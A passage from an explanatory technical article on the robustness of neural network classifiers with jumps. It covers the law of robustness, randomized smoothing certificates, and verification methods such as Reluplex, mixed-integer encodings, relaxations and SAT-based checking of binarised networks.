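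Isolated exceptions also affect this measure. Liu and Hansen take the sign function between −1 and 1, whose radius adds up to 1, and reverse its label only at 0.5 and −0.5. This reduces the total to 0.375 (they give 0.5), although a random input would almost never hit either point. They therefore define a second version of the measure that ignores exceptions with zero volume.

They prove two theorems about what networks can achieve. The first is that for any classification function f, any closed and bounded set of inputs and any ε > 0, there is a network that gives the correct label at every input in the set more than ε from f's decision boundary. One hidden layer is enough if it can have as many neurons as necessary. The activation must be a continuous, non-polynomial function, such as ReLU, with a non-zero slope at some point where its slope is continuous.

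The proof starts with ideal scores that, at each input, equal the distance to the boundary for the correct class and 0 for every other class. These scores are continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a large enough network can match them to within ε/2. Wherever the distance is more than ε, the network's score for the correct class is above ε/2 and all its other scores are below ε/2, so the network returns the right label.

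The second theorem uses the version that ignores exceptions with zero volume. For any measurable f on a closed and bounded set (measurable functions include any likely to arise in practice), there is a network whose class stability is at most ε₁ below f's and whose label differs from f's only on a set of volume less than ε₂. The network can also be chosen to match f at any finite list of points with a positive radius.

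So accurate and stable networks exist, even though the labels they return change discontinuously. The theorems don't bound the size of these networks, so they don't conflict with the result of Bastounis and colleagues about networks of a fixed size. They also don't provide a way to find such a network by training.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a lower bound on the size. They consider networks that predict a number, with p adjustable weights and biases (parameters), n training examples and d numbers in each input. Their result is that a network that fits noisy training data too well has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

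(ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise level, the average variance of the correct answer once we know the input, and the network's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε. If the correct answers are 1 and −1 and a tenth of them are flipped at random, for example, the noise level is 0.36. A network that reproduces every training answer, including the flipped ones, has ε = 0.36.

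If the network has as many parameters as there are training examples, the bound is about √d, or 28 for MNIST. To keep the Lipschitz constant at about 1, the network needs about nd parameters, which for MNIST is 60,000 × 784, or 47 million.

The theorem assumes that the parameters aren't enormous and that a small change to them changes the function only slightly. It also assumes isoperimetry, which says that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely strays far from its average. The probability that it differs from the average by t or more is at most

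2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the data. If d = 784 and c and L are both 1, at most 4% of inputs give an output more than 0.1 from the average. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this with a modest c, as do mixtures of several such clusters if there are not too many.

The proof is easiest to follow for labels that are 1 or −1 at random. A function that is almost always close to its average can't often be near both 1 and −1, so it fits at least one of the two labels with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). Fitting all n examples has a probability of about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can compute roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about

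exp(p − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p, which gives the bound.

About nd parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump on each training input, with a height equal to its label. In high dimensions random inputs are far apart, so the bumps needn't be steep. The function is robust because it memorises all n training inputs and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers.

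The noise assumption is essential, because without it a small, smooth function might fit the data perfectly. For example, the day-and-night classifier needs very few parameters for photographs with averages of 0.1 and 0.9. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could also avoid the need for a large network. Compressing a large network into a small one after training would not avoid that need, unless the large network was exponentially large.

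Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, where accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. The law predicts between one and ten million parameters if the effective dimension is between 15 and 150 instead of 784. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives between 10 and 100 billion parameters, but the robustly trained networks of the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative because nobody knows the right dimension or noise level.

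Later papers have relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that one of the 2022 paper's bounds grows like n^(1/d) for data in any bounded region. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 245 in two dimensions but only 1.01 in 784. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and training examples that are not independent.

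### A law for classifiers that jump

The original law isn't useful for labels, and the Lipschitz constant of the scores isn't a good substitute because rescaling them changes it. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for classifiers that uses class stability instead. In the paper, "margin" means the robustness radius, which is a distance in input space, and "co-margin" means the score margin.

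The proof assumes a bounded input space with isoperimetry and a finite collection of N classifiers, with p defined as the natural logarithm of N. A finite collection is a reasonable assumption for real programs. For example, a network with 32-bit weights has at most 2³² settings for each weight, so each weight adds at most about 22 to p. The law therefore covers quantised and spiking networks. The proof also requires p to be at least n, the input space to be connected, and the region with one of the two labels to include its boundary.

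Suppose that every classifier in the collection makes errors on at least a fraction R of all data, because of noisy labels or because the collection is too limited. If a classifier nevertheless has a training error of at most R − ε, then with high probability its class stability is at most about

(1/ε)·√(cp/(nd)),

or a few times √(c/d) if that is larger. When p is close to n, this is of order 1/√d. Von Berg and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs p to be about nd to combine a near-perfect fit with high stability.

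High stability is harder to reach than this formula suggests. On a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the equator. The most stable way to split the sphere into two equal classes is into hemispheres, which gives an average radius of only about 0.03, however many parameters the classifier has. A similar limit applies whenever isoperimetry holds with a modest c and both labels are common, because almost every input then lies within a few multiples of √(c/d) of the boundary.

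I think the law is more informative when the data form separate clusters, each with one dominant label, and von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to such mixtures. A classifier can then be very stable on average. It needs the extra parameters only if it fits the noisy labels, which it does by assigning different labels to small regions within the clusters. Bubeck and Sellke's law likewise requires extra parameters only for memorising exceptions.

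For infinite collections, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law for the average, over the data, of the score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the scores. This is the average Lipschitz certificate, so it is never larger than the class stability. This law requires continuous scores, so only the law for finite collections covers a network with step activations.

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

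Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons until the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly. They then attacked each test image with several methods at straight-line distances of up to 2, and recorded the size of the smallest successful change, or 2 if every attack failed. The attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images.

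On CIFAR-10, stability rose with width and then levelled off, roughly tracking test accuracy, which stayed around 50%. On MNIST, stability rose steadily with width for networks with four hidden layers. With eight layers it fell at first, apparently because the narrow networks had trained for up to seven passes through the data and the widest for two. When von Berg and colleagues trained every network for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout.

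These results agree with the law's direction but only weakly test its threshold of nd parameters. The widest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, while nd is 154 million, so stability levelled off well before the threshold. On MNIST, one set of experiments used up to 16,384 neurons per layer, or about 1.9 billion parameters, 40 times nd. More parameters don't guarantee stability, since the widest networks were less stable than narrower ones in a test on artificial data with a large spread, where isoperimetry is weak.

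The measurements also depend on the attacks. If wider networks are harder to attack for some reason other than a larger radius, they will look more stable than they are. This matters most for the MNIST networks with step activations, for which von Berg and colleagues report the same rise with width. Their attacks included DeepFool and projected gradient descent, which both follow gradients, so gradient masking may account for part of that rise.

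## Can averaging over noise make a discontinuous network robust?

Yes, but averaging creates a new, robust classifier and leaves the network itself unchanged. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. The network can be discontinuous anywhere. Lecuyer and colleagues, and then Li and colleagues, proved robustness guarantees for this method. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest guarantee possible from the label frequencies alone.

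Their noise is Gaussian, which means that each entry of the input gets its own random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If f is the original network's label (the base classifier), the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the label that f is most likely to give to x + noise.

### How averaging removes the jumps

A classifier that answers A when its single input x is positive and B otherwise has a jump at x = 0. When noise with σ = 0.5 is added to x, the probability of A is 2% at x = −1, 50% at x = 0, 58% at x = 0.1 and 98% at x = 1. The step becomes an S-shaped curve with a maximum slope of about 0.8.

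The same thing happens with any base classifier. The probability of A at x is the share of the noisy copies that land where f answers A. Moving x slightly moves the whole cloud of copies but doesn't change f. The old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, and the share can't change by more than the part that doesn't overlap. For a move of distance d, that part is at most about 0.4·d/σ. Each label's probability therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/σ, however often f jumps. (Tramèr and colleagues' attack on k-WTA networks relied on the same effect.)

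The smoothed classifier still returns a label, so its output jumps wherever the two leading labels are equally likely. But the label probabilities now serve as scores with a known Lipschitz constant. Suppose there are two labels and A has a probability of 0.9. This probability has to fall by 0.4 before A loses its majority. With σ = 0.5, the input has to move by at least 0.5 for that to happen.

A smooth average isn't always useful. If f alternates between two labels every millionth of a unit, it assigns each label to about half the noisy copies of any input, so the more common label has hardly any lead on which to base a robustness certificate.

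### The certified radius

Cohen and colleagues get more out of the same probabilities. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a position on the curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of such numbers are below 1.28. The theorem is that g keeps its label at every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than

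R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The theorem also holds if we replace p_A with a lower bound and p_B with an upper bound.

The proof is easiest with two labels. Suppose an attacker moves the input a distance d in some direction, and all we know about f is that it answers A on a share p_A of the cloud around x. We look for the f that would lose the most A's. The further a point lies in the direction of the move, the more common it is in the new cloud compared with the old one. The worst f therefore answers A on the part of the old cloud that lies furthest back, and B on everything ahead of it. Any other f with the same p_A has exchanged some points at the back for points further forward, which gives it more A's in the new cloud. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.)

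The worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. After the move, its probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, the boundary is 0.64 ahead. A move of 0.3 lowers the probability of A to 75% at worst, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. With more labels, the same argument shows that the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The two bounds meet at d = R.

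Nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because the network might be this worst f.

We can also read the theorem as a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. If we use Φ⁻¹ of each class's smoothed probability as its score, the margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2/σ. Dividing the margin by 2/σ gives R.

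This certificate can be much larger than the ordinary one. For the steep-ramp classifier at x = 0.3, the ordinary certificate was half a millionth. With σ = 0.5, p_A is 0.73 and smoothing certifies a radius of 0.3, which is within a millionth of the true radius. The ramp's steepness doesn't matter because smoothing uses only the labels. But smoothing hasn't made this classifier any more robust. Cohen and colleagues prove that if two classes meet at a single flat boundary, g is identical to f.

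### The sampling limit

No practical formula gives p_A for a neural network, so it has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower bound on p_A that has a 0.001 probability of being wrong. Reusing the first 100 would bias the estimate towards a label that had won by chance. They set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get label A, the lower bound is about 0.897. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p_A were known to be 0.9.

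Sampling is a much greater limitation when the vote is nearly unanimous. If the true probability is p, the probability that all n copies agree is pⁿ. A unanimous vote therefore rules out only values of p for which pⁿ is below 0.001, so the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n).

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
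| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

A classifier that answers A everywhere has an infinite radius, but with 100,000 noisy copies we can certify only 3.81σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies. The day-and-night classifier's daytime photographs are 11.2 away from the boundary, but with 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5 we could certify only 1.9.

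Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on 2019 hardware. Labeling one without a certificate, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certification still usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to g, an average over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, so an attacker may still be able to fool f with a tiny change.

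Nobody can compute g exactly, so a program classifies a limited number of noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label, or abstains if that label's lead is too small to trust. Cohen and colleagues set the threshold so that the program returns a label other than g's with a probability of at most 0.001. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise the abstention rate by moving the input, within the certified radius, to a point where A's probability is barely above one half. So the certificate makes a switch to another label very unlikely but doesn't prevent an abstention.

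The certificate can also be wrong. For each image, there is a chance of up to 0.001 that the random copies were misleading and the radius is too large. Among 500 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5. This guarantee no longer holds if someone repeats the procedure for one image and keeps the largest radius. Smoothing is therefore sound only with high probability, whereas the Lipschitz certificates that Brau and colleagues review are deterministic. The proof for smoothing also assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding can make a certificate false.

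### When every pixel can change

The radius is a straight-line distance, so it protects little against changes spread over many pixels. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size consists of 150,528 numbers. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one number by all 255 brightness steps, 100 numbers by 25 steps each, or 1,000 numbers by 8 steps each. If the attacker changes all of them equally, each can change by only about two thirds of a step.

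Changing d numbers by t each moves the input a distance of t·√d, so a certified radius of R covers changes of up to R/√d to every number. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists this formula for Gaussian noise. The tests of k-WTA networks allowed changes of 8 steps to every colour value. Certifying robustness to such changes on ImageNet would require a straight-line radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

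Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If we enlarge a picture from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, each pixel becomes 16 identical ones. Averaging those 16 cuts the noise to a quarter, so we can make σ four times as large and get four times the radius. But √d is also four times as large, so the radius divided by √d stays the same.

Changing the type of noise doesn't easily solve the problem. Hong and colleagues also list a distribution that depends only on the largest entry of the noise. Its radius per pixel is λ·log(1/(2(1 − p_A))), which doesn't contain d, but the largest entry is typically about d·λ. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each of the 150,528 numbers would therefore require a λ of about 0.000006. With p_A = 0.9, the radius per pixel would then be about 0.000009, compared with 0.0017 for Gaussian noise.

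Hong and colleagues propose giving each pixel its own noise level. This stretches the certified ball into an ellipsoid that allows larger changes where the noise is stronger. They report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii. The radius that holds in every direction still depends on the pixel with the least noise.

### Noise costs accuracy

For a given p_A and p_B, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise also hides more of the image, which lowers p_A. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.5 moves an image a distance of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. A network trained only on clean images has had no training examples this noisy, and Lin and colleagues show that its certified accuracy falls sharply. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base networks on noisy images.

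Averaging also shrinks small regions and can erase them. Suppose f outputs A between −0.5 and 0.5 and B everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, g outputs A only between about −0.47 and 0.47. With σ = 1, g never outputs A, because even at x = 0 only 38% of the noisy copies fall between −0.5 and 0.5. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that this shrinkage makes accuracy uneven across classes.

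In 2019, classifiers averaged over noise had an ordinary accuracy on ImageNet of 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, however, the certified radius could not exceed 0.95.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Cohen and colleagues reported the first column of certified accuracies below. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs, where random guessing among the 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time. The second column comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, who describe their results as the best to date.

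| Straight-line radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 1.5 | – | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 2.5 | – | 38% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

(Cohen and colleagues give σ = 0.5 as the noise level for the radius of 2. By their own formula, 100,000 copies can't certify more than 1.91 at that level, so the 19% probably belongs to σ = 1.)

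The radius formula hasn't changed since 2019, so the improvement comes from base networks that label noisy images better. Hedayatnia and colleagues build on a 2022 method by Carlini and colleagues, which cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two networks together form a single base classifier. But the cleaned image can differ from the original, so Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that leads to misleading cleaned images and train the classifier on those images.

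They tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so each percentage has a standard error of four or five points. The gain since 2019 is much larger than this error, but their lead of one to seven points over the best version of Carlini and colleagues' method is not.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22% in 2019 to 46.6%. At a radius of 0.25, the new method reaches 69.6%, less than the 74.9% of SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

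Cleaning every copy takes a lot of computation. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier diffusion method, which cleans in several steps, took 52 minutes for one ImageNet photograph. They trained a single network to label noisy images directly, and report that its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 5.3% higher on average than Carlini and colleagues', with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

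Lin and colleagues avoid the noisy runs altogether. They use the network's gradient at the original input to predict how noise will spread the scores, and then sample from that prediction. They report certificates up to 494 times faster on small devices, and higher certified accuracy. Their figures aren't comparable with the others because the samples come from an approximation of the network. For the steep ramp at x = 0.3, 27% of the noisy copies get the other label when σ = 0.5, but the gradient there is zero, so the method would predict that noise never changes the score. In a network of threshold neurons the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so this shortcut is least reliable for discontinuous networks.

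## How do verifiers handle kinks and jumps?

Verifiers handle both kinks and jumps by considering the two sides separately, because the neuron is affine on each side. Doing this for every neuron can take far too long, so most verifiers first try a proof with a simplified version of the activation. This shortcut works much better for kinks than for jumps.

### A problem small enough to solve by hand

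Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. Its score for A is always 1.2. Its score for B is the larger of the two inputs, which a ReLU network computes as y + ReLU(x − y). We want to prove that the label is A everywhere in this square, so we need to show that the score margin

1.2 − y − ReLU(x − y)

is always positive. Its smallest value is 0.2, because the larger input is at most 1.

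The method that needs the least computation is to calculate the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity in turn. These are called interval bounds. Here x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and the margin is at least 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the margin is always positive. The bound is so low because it combines y = 1 with x − y = 1, which would require x to be 2.

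### Case splitting

Reluplex, a method that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, gives an exact answer. Amir, Wu and colleagues explain it and extend it to sign neurons in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020). Reluplex treats each neuron's input and output as unknowns and searches for a counterexample. If r is the ReLU's output, a counterexample to our claim must satisfy y + r ≥ 1.2. Every condition is linear except r = ReLU(x − y). Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear conditions, can solve large systems of such conditions quickly.

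Reluplex starts by solving the linear conditions alone. It might find x = 0, y = 1 and r = 0.2, but r should be ReLU(−1), which is 0. Setting r to 0 violates y + r ≥ 1.2, so Reluplex repairs that next and continues. If these repairs don't converge, it splits the problem into two cases. A counterexample would require y ≥ 1.2 when the neuron is off, because r is then 0, and x ≥ 1.2 when it is on, because r is then x − y. Both are impossible, and the two cases cover the whole square, so the claim is true.

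This procedure is sound and complete if the arithmetic is exact, but it may have to check as many as 2^N cases for N neurons. Good bounds reduce that number. For example, if a verifier can show that a ReLU's input is always at least 3, the neuron is always on and needs no split.

### The mixed-integer encoding

We can also hand the choice between on and off to a general-purpose optimiser. Suppose we already know that a ReLU's input t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. We add an unknown a that must be either 0 or 1, and require

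r ≥ 0, r ≥ t, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ t − l·(1 − a).

If a is 1, the last condition becomes r ≤ t, and since r ≥ t, r must equal t. If a is 0, the third condition gives r ≤ 0, so r is 0 and t can't be positive. The four conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Minimising a linear function when some unknowns must be whole numbers is called mixed-integer programming. In our example, it finds the true minimum of 0.2.

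### The triangle relaxation

If we let a be any number between 0 and 1, we get an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. Eliminating a leaves

r ≥ 0, r ≥ t, r ≤ u·(t − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of r against t, these conditions enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. Such a set is called a relaxation. It contains every output the neuron can produce, so any bound that holds for the relaxation also holds for the network. Because it also includes outputs the neuron can't produce, a counterexample found in the relaxation may not be a counterexample for the network.

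In our example l is −1 and u is 1, so r is at most (x − y + 1)/2. Substituting this into the margin gives a lower bound of

0.7 − x/2 − y/2,

whose smallest value is −0.3, at x = y = 1. This is better than −0.8 but still not enough. At that corner the relaxation allows r to be 0.5, although ReLU(0) is 0.

We can also use the substitution to avoid linear programming. We replace each neuron with a straight line above or below it, work back through the layers until only the inputs are left, and find the worst corner of the box from the signs of the coefficients. This method, called linear bound propagation, suits graphics processors because it is mostly matrix multiplication. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses it and adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

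### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines relaxation with splitting. The verifier calculates a bound for the whole problem and stops if that bound is positive. Otherwise it splits the problem, calculates a bound for each part, and splits again only the parts it hasn't proved. In our single-neuron example, splitting the problem into the on and off cases completes the proof.

The verifier can also split the inputs. Halving both ranges gives four smaller squares, and the triangle relaxation proves the claim on three of them. On the fourth, where both inputs are at least 0.5, the bound is −0.05. Cutting that square into four finishes the proof, with seven squares in total. Splitting the inputs works well for networks with few inputs, but halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would create 2^784 boxes, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split neurons instead.

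The order of the splits matters a lot. Amir and colleagues prefer to split neurons in early layers, because fixing those tightens the bounds on all later layers. They also prefer neurons whose input range is balanced around the threshold. Splitting a range from −10 to 10 gives two parts of similar difficulty, while splitting −10 to 1 gives one easy part and one almost as hard as the original.

### Why piecewise linearity matters more than continuity

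Case splitting gives exact answers because the network is affine in each case. Networks of step neurons are also affine in each case, even though they are discontinuous.

The activation tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. It is continuous but not piecewise linear, so no finite number of splits makes it affine, and a verifier has to enclose it between straight lines. These bounds can be very accurate. If a tanh neuron's input can vary by w in either direction, the tightest convex relaxation is off by at most about 0.39w². For w = 0.1 this is 0.004, compared with 0.05 for a ReLU whose kink is in the middle of the range.

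Branch and bound on the inputs will therefore eventually prove that a tanh network's margin is positive if the margin's minimum is above zero. If the minimum is exactly zero, the splitting may never end. It isn't known whether any algorithm could settle every such case. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for certain networks with smooth activations, this question is equivalent to an open problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. In practice, a minimum of exactly zero is rare, and verifiers run out of time much more often.

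### A kink compared with a jump

For one neuron whose input t can be anything from −w to w, we can compare what the tightest convex relaxations of ReLU and the step function allow at t = 0, where both functions output 0.

| | ReLU | Step |
|---|---|---|
| True output at t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest output allowed, any w | w/2 | 1 |
| Highest output allowed, w = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Highest output allowed, w = 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 |
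| Highest output allowed after splitting at 0 | 0 | 0 on the off side |

A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the error at the jump doesn't shrink. The step function is 0 at t = −w and 1 just to the right of t = 0. The line between those two points has a height of almost 1 at t = 0, however small w is.

This can ruin a proof. Consider the margin

0.5 + σ(t) − σ(t),

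where σ is the activation and the network contains two copies of the same neuron. The copies cancel, so the margin is always 0.5. But a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately has to allow for the first copy being at its lowest and the second at its highest. With ReLU, this gives a lower bound of 0.5 − w/2, which is positive as soon as w is less than 1. With a step, the bound is −0.5 for every w. Real networks seldom contain exact copies, but they may contain neurons that respond to nearly the same thing.

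Splitting at the threshold fixes this, because both copies are 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Repeatedly halving the input range fixes it only if one of the cuts falls exactly on the threshold. With several inputs, the threshold is usually a slanted surface, so some boxes will always straddle it. A verifier for threshold networks therefore needs to split neurons even when there are few inputs.

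A verifier can still prove robustness across a jump if the margin is large enough. In the earlier majority vote of three sign neurons, the third neuron can output either −1 or 1 when x and y are both between 0.4 and 0.6. The first two always output 1 in that box, so interval bounds prove that the score is at least 1.

For very steep ReLU networks, the advantage of kinks over jumps is mainly theoretical. In the ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 within a millionth of a unit, the first neuron's input is a million times x. We would have to restrict x to within 0.2 millionths of zero to bring the neuron's relaxation error at zero below 0.1. With any larger box, the relaxation is about as uninformative as it is for a jump. Case splitting still works perfectly, because the ramp has only three regions.

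### Values exactly at the jump

Continuity does help with one step of the proof. A continuous function on a closed box always has a smallest value, so a verifier can calculate the minimum margin and check whether it is positive. A function with a jump may have no smallest value. For x between 0 and 1, take the margin

x + 1 − step(x).

At x = 0 the step is 0 and the margin is 1. Everywhere else the step is 1 and the margin is x. The margin is always positive, but it gets as close to zero as we like.

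Linear programs can include conditions such as x ≥ 0, but not strict inequalities such as x > 0. The encoding of the step's "on" side therefore has to include x = 0, so the solver can return x = 0 with a step output of 1 and a margin of 0. Running the network at x = 0 shows that this counterexample is false, since the real margin there is 1, but the verifier still has no proof.

The same thing happens in an example from Amir and colleagues. Their network computes

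sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2)

for x between −1 and 1, and they look for its lowest output. Interval bounds give −2. The relaxation gives −8/9, at x = −1/3. The first neuron's input is exactly 0 at that point, and the relaxation sets its output to −1, although the paper defines sign(0) as 1. The true minimum is 0. (In this case we can recover it, because two signs can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, and −8/9 rules out −2.)

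Amir and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by leaving a small gap between the two cases when they split a sign neuron. The negative case requires the neuron's input to be at most −ε, where ε is a small positive constant, so the cases no longer overlap. But they no longer cover inputs between −ε and 0. If the only counterexamples lie in that gap, the verifier will wrongly report that the property holds. Amir and colleagues say the method is sound and complete if ε is small enough for the given network and property.

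We can avoid this problem completely inside a binarised network. When the weights and incoming values are all −1 or 1, every weighted sum is a whole number. We can then move each threshold halfway between two whole numbers without changing any output, so that no sum falls exactly on a jump.

### Verifying binarised networks

Whole-number sums also make it possible to treat a binarised network as a problem in pure logic. Take a neuron with three inputs, weights 1, 1 and −1, and a threshold at zero. It outputs 1 if at least two of these statements are true: the first input is 1 (p), the second input is 1 (q), the third input is −1 (r). As a logical formula, this is

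(p or q) and (p or r) and (q or r).

Translating every neuron this way gives one long formula. A SAT solver, which searches for true/false values that satisfy a formula, can then look for a counterexample. The same method works for larger neurons, but their translations are more complicated. According to Amir and colleagues, all earlier verifiers for binarised networks used this method, and none could handle networks that mix sign neurons with other types.

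One method that can handle jumps uses SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories"), combining logical case splits with a solver for linear conditions. It extends Marabou, a verifier based on Reluplex, to support sign neurons, whose output jumps at zero. It was tested on two networks.

| | Handwritten digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Network | six binarised blocks of 10 or 50 neurons | two convolutional blocks with three and two filters |
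| Accuracy | 90% | 71% |
| Robustness questions | 500 | 300 |
| Time limit for each | 5,000 seconds | 7,200 seconds |
| Questions settled | 458 | 203 |

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because half of the 500 questions allowed every pixel to change by 1 or more. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 is enough to turn black into white, and counterexamples for most of those questions should be easy to find.

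On the clothing network, the 138 proofs took an average of 9 seconds, while the 65 counterexamples took an average of 22 minutes. An ordinary attack might have found some of these much sooner. The number of proofs hardly depended on the size of the permitted change. Marabou proved robustness for 23 of 50 images when each pixel could change by 0.05, and for 20 of 50 when it could change by 0.3. This network applies the sign function directly to its input, so the reason may be that few pixels were close to the threshold.

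Marabou settled 218 of the 500 digit questions with its default strategy of halving the inputs, and 458 when it split sign neurons in the order described above. Turning off either of the two features that use relaxations slightly increased the number of questions settled. Amir and colleagues hadn't yet worked out why. The result would make sense if the relaxations of jumps were too loose to justify the time spent calculating them.

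Networks with jumps can be verified quickly. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, report verifying binarised image classifiers hundreds to thousands of times faster than real-valued networks with the same architecture. They modified a SAT solver to handle "at least k of these" conditions directly. They also trained the networks to have few connections and low thresholds, which makes the formulas easier to solve, so the verification speed depends on being able to choose the network.

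### Quantised networks and tighter relaxations

An activation that rounds to levels s apart needs a whole-number unknown k instead of a choice between 0 and 1. The output is s·k, with

s·k − s/2 ≤ t ≤ s·k + s/2.

Both neighbouring levels satisfy these conditions at a tie, so false counterexamples are possible here too. But the jump is only s high, so the tightest relaxation near it is off by at most s. For an activation with 256 levels between 0 and 1, s is about 0.004. A single error of that size rarely matters, but errors across thousands of neurons can add up.

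Anh-Nguyen and Huchette improve the relaxation for all staircase functions, which they define to include ReLU, sign and quantised activations. They describe the smallest convex set that contains every possible combination of a neuron's individual inputs and its output, whereas the triangle uses only the range of the neuron's weighted sum. In our first example, this set excludes the false counterexample at x = y = 1, because that point is a corner of the square, where the set contains only the true output, 0. The lower bound on the margin rises from −0.3 to exactly 0.2, without any splitting.

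Describing this set can take exponentially many inequalities, so Anh-Nguyen and Huchette start with a few and add another only when the current solution violates it. They give a fast procedure for finding a violated inequality and report that it shortens exact verification.

### How hard is the problem?

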